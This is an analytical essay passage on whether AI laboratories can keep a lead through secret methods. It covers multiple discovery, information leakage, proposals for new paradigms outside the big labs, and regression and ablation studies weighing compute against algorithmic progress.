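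Galileo would have disagreed with Altman about how much the news helped. In *The Assayer* (1623), he wrote that it had prompted him to think about the problem but denied that it had made the problem any easier. Galileo was defending his claim to credit, much as Altman may have been defending OpenAI's. Their disagreement matters less than it seems for how fast ideas spread, because a competitor that starts looking sooner will usually finish sooner.

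In the example with five rivals, suppose the first company releases a product before anyone else has found the method, and the news cuts each rival's average search from 24 months to six. The first rival is then expected to succeed 6/5 = 1.2 months after the release, and the last after 13.7 months instead of 54.8. The few months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are consistent with such an effect. If all five rivals had been ignoring the right approach, a successful product could also end the three-year delay at once, provided it gave them some idea of what they had missed.

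### How soon information leaks

In the third mechanism, competitors learn of an idea without discovering it themselves. The economist Edwin Mansfield was the first to measure this systematically, in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

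These figures support the claim that companies cannot keep secrets for long, but not that secrets last only a few months. A year is a long time in AI because, at Amodei's rate of improvement, a company that kept all its methods secret for that long would need only a quarter of its rivals' compute to get the same result. AI secrets may leak sooner than those in Mansfield's survey because researchers change employers so often, but the survey covered ordinary industrial firms, so it can't be used to estimate how much sooner.

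A firm may also have information well before it uses it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how ideas spread through the American economy by counting the years between a piece of work and later citations of it. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. The delay for science between universities and firms was about three years. These delays are much longer than Mansfield's, partly because a firm has to do its own work before it can cite the earlier work. Mansfield's figure of a year is therefore an estimate of when a rival could begin copying, and the replication lag would also depend on how long the copying took.

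### Discoveries that nobody repeats

The main objection to the argument from multiple discovery is that its examples were selected. Merton and Barber studied discoveries they already knew more than one person had made, so their list cannot show what share of all discoveries are multiple. Discoveries that nobody repeated are missing from the list, as they are from the examples of GCHQ's and IBM's secrets. The double refutation attracted attention because two companies had the same result, so it is also a selected case.

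Publication creates a bias in the opposite direction. When someone publishes a discovery, other people stop looking for it, including some who were close to finding it. Merton's claim that many single discoveries were multiples in the making rests partly on this. Others can keep looking for an AI method that is kept secret, so it might have more independent finders than the published record would suggest.

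In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated the missing cases by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. Chance alone would leave 368 apples untouched, 368 grabbed by one person, 184 by two, 61 by three and 15 by four. The last three numbers are close to Merton and Barber's counts of 179 discoveries with two finders, 51 with three and 17 with four.

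In Price's model, 368 of the 1,000 people have an apple to themselves. If discoveries work the same way, a company with a new method would have a 37% chance of being its only finder, even though the model fits the famous cases of multiple discovery well. But in the model every discovery is equally easy to find, and a method that is harder than average would be more likely to have a single finder. The model also has no time in it, so it cannot show whether a second finder would arrive in a month or in ten years.

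AI companies could supply much better evidence. Each has dated records of the methods it found, including those it no longer uses, and could compare them with what others later published. The comparison would include methods that nobody else found, which Merton and Barber could not count.

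## The view that the next paradigm may come from outside the leading laboratories

Some people expect the next paradigm to come from a small team, a university or a new company, because companies that work along the same lines can all overlook the same alternative. They think large language models, on which the leading laboratories have built their businesses, lack something that more compute will not supply.

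Three people have argued for this view in detail: Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain; Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. LeCun and Sutskever have each raised more than $1 billion to look for the next paradigm. Byrnes hopes nobody finds it soon, because he thinks its developers would not know how to make the resulting AI safe.

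### Byrnes's case for a sudden new paradigm

Byrnes (2025) predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that a small group will one day develop superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost everything) with few resources and hardly any warning.

Byrnes starts from the belief that language models will never pass his test, which is to write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He doesn't argue the point at length, but he attributes the power of language models almost entirely to imitation of human text, which gives them human knowledge quickly and no clear way to go far beyond it.

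Byrnes's evidence that a better method exists is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for growing a brain fit in the genome, and one brain design produced farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does. The brain shows that such a method is possible, but it is weaker evidence that the method is simple enough for a few people to find. Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away.

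One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes associates this objection with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He concedes that sudden, overdue breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, and a proof came in November 2026, with the use of AI. The example still shows that a valuable answer can go undiscovered for a long time. But it also suggests that AI may find the next paradigm, which would give the companies with the best AI an advantage. Byrnes, however, expected language models to remain research tools, comparable to a programming library.

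Byrnes expects the new method to need very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level ability, or at least that training would take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second at best, would need 23 days. This roughly agrees with his estimate of a couple of weeks on similar equipment, but the thousandfold figure rests on his theories about what the brain computes.

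Byrnes also thinks it would take little research, between 0 and 30 person-years, to get the method from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He reads *AI 2027* as implying millions of person-years. He compares the method to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work on such a program goes into reaching the level of a skilled human, and getting well past that level takes little more. Language models, by contrast, were useful early because they could repeat what people had written.

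The time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence would then be two years at most, and possibly less than a week. Byrnes doubts that the developers would release a product in that time. They would need little money for compute, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers.

Byrnes thinks obscurity matters more than secrecy, because the researchers most likely to find the method are testing ideas on toy models and posting their papers and code online. The essential idea could therefore be public for years, among hundreds of others, without anyone taking it as a warning. Once it worked, tens of thousands of groups could afford to use it. A group that wanted to slow down for safety tests would need both a long lead and excellent secrecy, and Byrnes thinks even these would gain it months rather than years.

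A commenter on the essay disputes that the breakthrough would be sudden. The commenter argues that a weaker version of the method would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models and run it on their largest computers. Somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's. The comment adds that today's language models took many years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

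Byrnes anticipates this objection, arguing that something specific would have to hold the method back and that he cannot see what. He adds that developers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. The history of language models supports the commenter's view, since they were not quick to build even though their core is simple. If an early version needs a large cluster, the leading laboratories could overtake whoever had the idea.

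### LeCun and world models

LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is an understanding of the physical world. After about 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. Smith (2025) describes its goal as building "world models", systems that understand physics and have lasting memory.

A world model predicts how a situation will develop, including the results of different actions. A robot could use one to predict the results of several ways of moving a full cup and choose one that spills nothing. AMI described its models similarly in a statement that Singapore EDB quotes.

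At a Paris conference in July 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He has often put numbers on this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second, so the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

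about as much as the text used to train a large language model. Bytes are a crude measure, though. A child looking at the same room for an hour receives billions of them and learns little from most.

LeCun's method is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network reduces part of a video to a compact description, and another uses it to predict the description of a hidden part. The system can then leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, whereas a system that predicts pixels has to predict them all. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports that in September 2026 LeCun was still arguing against predicting pixels.

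The best-known result predates AMI. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained a model on over a million hours of online video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that newer preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but found that current models were still brittle. The approach therefore has some experimental support, but much of it came from a very large company.

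Investors have given AMI time to improve on this. In March 2026, when it was less than three months old, it raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia and Samsung among the investors.

World Labs, a start-up co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has gone further towards a product. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that takes in text, images, video and 3D data, and can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs. The company reports that the model beats the best specialised models at 3D reconstruction. But Atlas is a kind of Transformer and improves with more training compute, so it looks more like an extension of the existing paradigm to new data than a replacement for it. Richer companies could presumably scale up something similar.

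New companies are not necessarily more open than old ones. According to Begeek's *World models* (2026), world-model start-ups sometimes keep their exact plans even from their partners and suppliers, because they fear that rivals would copy them or get to market first.

### Sutskever's return to an age of research

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thought it was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

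Sutskever thinks today's models lack reliable generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a student who practised for 100. He also qualifies a favourite example of LeCun's, that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people for vision and movement, which makes the comparison with machines partly unfair. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people learn those efficiently too. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning, and that a machine could probably use it.

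He would not tell Patel what the method might be, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". So an outsider can be as secretive as a leading laboratory. Like Altman, however, he expected a successful product to prompt rivals to work out the method. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

SSI had raised $3 billion by then and had published no results. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 and has been more open. Its *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) showed when low-rank adaptation works as well as retraining all of a model's parameters, which is useful within the current paradigm but doesn't introduce a new one.

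### Do small teams make more disruptive discoveries?

The main statistical support for expecting radical ideas from small groups is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published in 2019. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their measure of disruption relies on later citations. If a paper replaces the work it builds on, later authors should cite it without citing its sources. If it only develops that work, they should cite both. The score is

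D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃),

where n₁ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ the number that cite both, and n₃ the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 to 1. A paper with n₁ = 6, n₂ = 1 and n₃ = 3 scores 0.5.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Between teams of one and teams of 50, the average paper's disruption fell by 70 percentiles, the average software project's by 50 and the average patent's by 30. Most of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same people's work in smaller and larger teams, so it is not due only to who joins which kind of team. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, and their work took longer to succeed, if it succeeded at all.

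Alexander Petersen and colleagues have since criticised the measure, arguing in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that scores move towards zero as reference lists get longer. Suppose the paper above had listed more references, and 30 further works cited those references but not the paper itself. Its score would fall from 0.5 to 5/40, or 0.125, although its influence was the same. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades, so part of the link between team size and disruption scores may be spurious.

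A small team can also work inside a large company. The Transformer paper had eight authors, who did the work at Google. The 2019 study is therefore better evidence for giving small groups freedom than for expecting those groups to be outside the leading laboratories.

### Working without sight of the best solution

Wang later worked on a model that is more relevant to insiders and outsiders. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks. Their nine datasets ranged from superconductors and protein structures to AI benchmarks and Formula 1. For each task, they recorded when an attempt beat the previous best.

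New records came in bursts separated by long gaps. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. Progress was faster than if every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, but slower than if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which a solution has many parts, and its overall result is the weighted sum of their scores. An innovator can make a radical attempt, which redraws every part at random, or an incremental one, which keeps the best existing solution and redraws one part until it improves, then moves on to the next. In incremental attempts, improving one part opens the way to improving another, which produces bursts. Radical attempts are independent draws, so the last of n attempts has only a 1/n chance of being the best.

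Outsiders who can't see the best solution can't refine it, so they have to beat it by making a larger leap or by improving a worse solution. In the model, the chance that the nth attempt sets a record falls in proportion to 1/ln n for insiders, who can see the best solution, and 1/n for outsiders. Between the hundredth and the ten-thousandth attempt, the insiders' chance halves while the outsiders' falls by a factor of 100.

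Yin and Wang tested these predictions on competitions. In a series of programming contests, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in periods when everyone could see the leading entries as in periods when the entries were hidden. In closed data-science competitions, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as the model predicts. Neither test involved AI companies, and a contest's scoring rule is fixed from the start, whereas a new paradigm may do badly on existing tests before it does well.

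In this model, outsiders try radical ideas because they have little else to try, not because they are better at them. Whether they find the next paradigm first depends on how many radical attempts each side makes. Suppose the leading laboratories make 1,000 attempts, of which 2% are radical, and outsiders make 100, of which 60% are radical. The outsiders then make 60 radical attempts and the laboratories 20, so if all are equally promising, the outsiders have a 75% chance of making the first successful leap. If the laboratories raised their radical share to 20%, the outsiders' chance would drop to 23%. Sutskever's complaint that scaling made "everyone" do the same thing implies that the laboratories' share is low, but nobody outside them knows the actual figure.

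### Proving an idea at scale

A small team may have the right idea but be unable to show that it works. Patel raised this problem with Sutskever, pointing out that the Transformer became dominant only as people confirmed its value with more and more compute. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which one was the next Transformer.

Sutskever answered that important ideas had been demonstrated with little compute. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he thought might equal about two of today's. He also argued that rivals' budgets are less impressive than they look, because much of their compute serves customers and the rest is divided among many projects. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. If OpenAI divided that equally among 20 lines of research, each would get $250–300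 million a year, whereas SSI could spend $1 billion a year for three years on a single one.

That makes it plausible that a well-funded start-up could confirm an idea, but the start-up might not stay ahead, because a leading laboratory could move its whole budget to the idea once it looked promising. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if a new paradigm were invented in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. The essay adds that these laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If so, outsiders have more time to find one first, but less chance of staying ahead with it. Only a method that needs as little compute as the one Byrnes imagines would make the laboratories' computers irrelevant.

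### Buying the team

A large company can also hire away a start-up's people. Meta tried to acquire SSI while the start-up was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. Sutskever refused, but his co-founder, who was SSI's chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever told Patel that nobody else from SSI had gone with him. Thinking Machines lost more people, as its co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025 and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

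People also move in the other direction. LeCun left Meta, and ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limits in language models. A founder who can raise $1 billion before having a product doesn't need to sell the company, but colleagues can still leave.

### The sceptics' predictions in late 2026

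Language models have done much better than their critics expected. Byrnes wrote that they would never be autonomous researchers, and a little over a year later an internal Claude model found the core algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. LeCun's doubts about language models in the physical world also look weaker. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is far from reliable, and a simulation is easier than a real environment, but the model was not designed for robots.

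Sutskever's claim about generalisation is harder to judge. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The models can evidently handle much more novelty than before. They may still need far more training than a person to reach that point, which was half of Sutskever's complaint.

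The test most relevant to the next paradigm gave more support to the sceptics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. As of October, these models still seemed to lack something needed to find a new way to train AI.

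None of this refutes Byrnes's argument from the brain, because language models could keep improving while a far more efficient method remained undiscovered. The bigger problem for the outsiders is that they may run out of time. Byrnes's range is about 2030 to 2050 and Sutskever's is 2030 to 2045, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the leading laboratories could have millions of artificial researchers looking for the next paradigm before a small human team finds it.

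## The view that computing power decides who leads

Even if an outsider finds the next paradigm, the companies with the largest computers might benefit most. People who hold this view think that methods matter but that they spread, or that several companies find them, while computing power stays with whoever can pay for it. A secret method is then worth only as much as the extra compute a rival would need to do without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If Amodei is right that better methods cut costs about fourfold a year, a year's growth in compute is worth slightly more than a year's lead in secret methods.

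Two MIT groups that share some members have produced much of the evidence. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of hundreds of finished models. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt old training methods to find out how much compute the newer ones save.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues collected the scores and training compute of 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores are for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after a correction for guessing. They fitted this equation:

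ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score y. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 69% has log-odds of about 0.8. The terms on the right are:

- **β₀**, a constant.
- **β_c log₁₀(c)**, the effect of training compute c. The formula for compute is c = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.
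- **δ_t**, the effect of the period in which the model came out, which stands for methods that all developers share.
- **ν_j**, the effect of the developer, which stands for a lasting private advantage or "secret sauce".
- **ε**, whatever is peculiar to the individual model.

The estimate of β_c is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would lift a model from 50% to 69%. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023), for the same compute and developer. To turn this into a compute factor, divide it by the effect of a tenfold increase and raise 10 to the result:

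10^(0.692 / 0.789) = 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5.

A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a model from the last.

The same conversion gives each developer a factor relative to small developers, which is 2.3 for DeepSeek and just over 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. Efficiency also varies widely among models from a single company, where one at the 10th percentile would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

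At the frontier, compute grew by much more than any of these factors. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best model of the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% with about 5,000 times as much compute. The improvement is 2.5 in log-odds, to which compute contributes 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while effects specific to the two models subtract 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals.

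Methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and private and shared methods contributed about equally.

### Weak points in the 80–90% figure

The figure applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained even after allowing for the period and the developer.

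The evidence for this view also depends on guesses about compute that developers keep secret. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from LifeArchitect.ai. If that estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1. An overestimate would also make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, as it does in this study.

Mertens and colleagues checked this by removing the 16 models whose compute came from the website. DeepSeek's V3 then became the best model, and compute still made the largest contribution, 1.5. But they appear to have overcounted V3's compute. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches the formula only if all 671 billion parameters are counted. With 37 billion, V3 took about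 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or four times as much as Llama 2 70B. At 0.789 per tenfold increase, compute then accounts for about 0.5 of an improvement of 1.8. This estimate is rough, because correcting the data would also change the coefficients, but it suggests that better methods and data account for most of the improvement in that comparison. The overcount would also help explain why DeepSeek, which is known for efficiency, has a factor of only 2.3.

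The results for large models alone are also less favourable to compute. Mertens and colleagues ran the regression separately on the 61 largest models from major developers. There, ten times the compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds, and the effect of the last period is 0.799. Shared progress is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.799/0.467), or about 51, instead of 7.5. A 5,000-fold increase in compute would still add 1.7 to the log-odds, the largest single contribution to GPT-4.5's improvement. But estimates from 61 models are imprecise.

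The estimates are least informative about the companies that matter most for secrecy. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, which implies a compute factor of about 10. The rough 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.2 to 550, so the results are consistent with OpenAI having no private advantage or an enormous one. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain.

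The regression also estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole period, so it captures lasting advantages better than temporary ones. Suppose a company finds a secret worth a factor of 10 and uses it in only one of its five models before everyone else learns it. Averaged in log terms, the secret raises the company's effect by a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.6, and the regression attributes the rest to that one model. Some of the 41-fold spread within companies could therefore come from secrets that lasted a few months.

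"Secret sauce" is also a broad category that includes secret methods, better data, engineering skill and the use of larger models to train smaller ones. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model that marks the end of the 50-fold fall, by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and using that larger model to train it by distillation. The formula counts only the compute used to train the small model itself, so part of what looks like a clever method is compute used to train or run another model.

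### Reasoning models and later evidence

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their compute estimate, 6ND, does not count the compute a model uses while answering. They report that when these models are included, scale explains less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor. Their data also end in March 2025, before reasoning models had become the norm. Epoch AI has since pointed out that capabilities improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. In one of its examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well.

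Other recent evidence supports the case for compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of compute in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The estimates draw on about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six tests. On four of the tests, limits fitted to older models held to within 2% for newer ones. The limit in mathematics kept rising, possibly because reasoning training added abilities that pretraining compute does not measure. A new training method can therefore raise the scores that models reach with the same pretraining compute on some tasks while making little difference on others.

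### How large a compute lead looks

Even if compute explains most of the difference between two models, the difference may not matter much to users. Mertens and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in compute raises a model's log-odds by 0.789. If one developer has 1,000 times the compute of another and the same methods, its model's log-odds are therefore higher by 3 × 0.789, or 2.4. That would raise a score of 10% by 44 points, to 54%, but a score of 90% by only nine points, to 99%.

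*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap between their scores eventually shrinks towards zero. On a measure with no limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute.

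One example involves two software engineers who use AI agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The second wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and will keep preferring the model with the most compute. Compute is more likely to decide who leads in the second kind of work, which may well include AI research.

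### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from the results of published models that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues started from that estimate and tried to find out by experiment which methods made models more efficient, something a regression on finished models can't show.

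Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text). Moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Newer learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. Together, the gains they could measure or find in the literature came to less than 100-fold for small models, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

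They found most of it by training models of different sizes. They compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. The LSTM needed about six times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

Their fitted curves show why the gap widens. Above a floor of 1.9, which no model can get below, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes 19% of the remaining loss for the Transformer but only 14% for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM with compute C:

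f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28.

The gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It is about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and, if the curves continue, about 650 at 10²³.

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger model and only a little for more training text. In 2022 DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, and demonstrated this with its Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the saving, which gives a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³.

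In their 2026 conference version, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. Scale-dependent innovations contributed a factor of 2,700, or 89% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. A further factor of 3.2 remained unexplained and might come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small improvements.

The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result involves extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. In a revision of November 2026, Gundlach and colleagues lowered the total to 3,360 and showed that changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is more certain, because it appears within the range they tested.

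### What "algorithmic progress" measures

These results change what an estimate like Ho and colleagues' means. Suppose developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger. By 2025 their models would be even further ahead of an LSTM with the same compute than in 2018, and a method that fits a steady trend to published results would attribute the difference to new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger Transformers of one modern design would appear to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with an ordinary Transformer.

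Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He divides progress since the Transformer into five kinds:

- improvements to the core learning method, which he thinks add up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year
- techniques that let models handle long texts
- engineering for particular hardware, which eventually reaches a ceiling because no chip can be more than fully busy
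- better training data, including the outputs of larger models
- changes such as reasoning training that add abilities rather than efficiency

As a check, Byrnes compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with nanochat, a program that trains a model of similar ability. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training the nanochat model costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. These are guesses, and Byrnes points out that he has never trained a language model.

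He also suspects that Amodei's fourfold annual gain counts some progress twice. If a company buys more chips and finds it harder to keep them all in use, utilisation might fall from 60% to 40%. When engineers bring it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider counting chips would already have included that gain under compute.

An experiment on Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tests part of this breakdown. It combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. At the largest size, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. The improvement from recipes amounts to 24% a year, close to Byrnes's estimate. But small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text. Many changes to the recipes were also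 meant to make very large training runs possible, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit.

If core methods improve by only 30% a year, a company that keeps a year of those improvements secret gains a factor of 1.3 rather than 4. Better data can also be kept private, and a large collection of text is harder to steal than an idea that a departing employee can remember. A company's secrets could therefore be valuable even if few of them are algorithmic breakthroughs.

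Ho has accepted much of the criticism. In the Epoch AI essay that gives tenfold a year as its best guess, he agreed that scale-dependent innovations explain much of what he had measured. He also discussed the economist Parker Whitfill's objection that Ho's model assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Without that assumption, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

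The rate of efficiency progress also matters for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra compute or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

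### Methods that need scale to show their value

Like multi-query attention, a scale-dependent innovation can seem unimportant, even after publication, until somebody with a lot of compute tries it. For example, by Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a university that tested the Chinchilla correction with 10²⁰ FLOP would have saved about 20% of its compute, which it could easily have attributed to chance or better tuning. A company with 10²³ FLOP would have cut its compute by a factor of seven.

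Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues understated the effect. They assigned mixture-of-experts models a constant 2-fold gain, but one group has estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain grows with compute. The gain from reasoning training probably depends on scale too, because a model too weak to solve any of the problems has no successes to learn from. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

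Small experiments can also make an innovation look better than it is. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If a company keeps the results of its large tests secret, a rival has to repeat the expensive failures as well as the successes.

But such a secret protects a company mainly from developers with much less compute. Forethought argues that as computers grow, scale-dependent methods become easier to find because their advantage becomes too large to miss. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a huge margin on the computers of 2026. The same argument suggests that limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Using the study's first version, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with the 155-fold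 gain the same methods would have achieved at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP.

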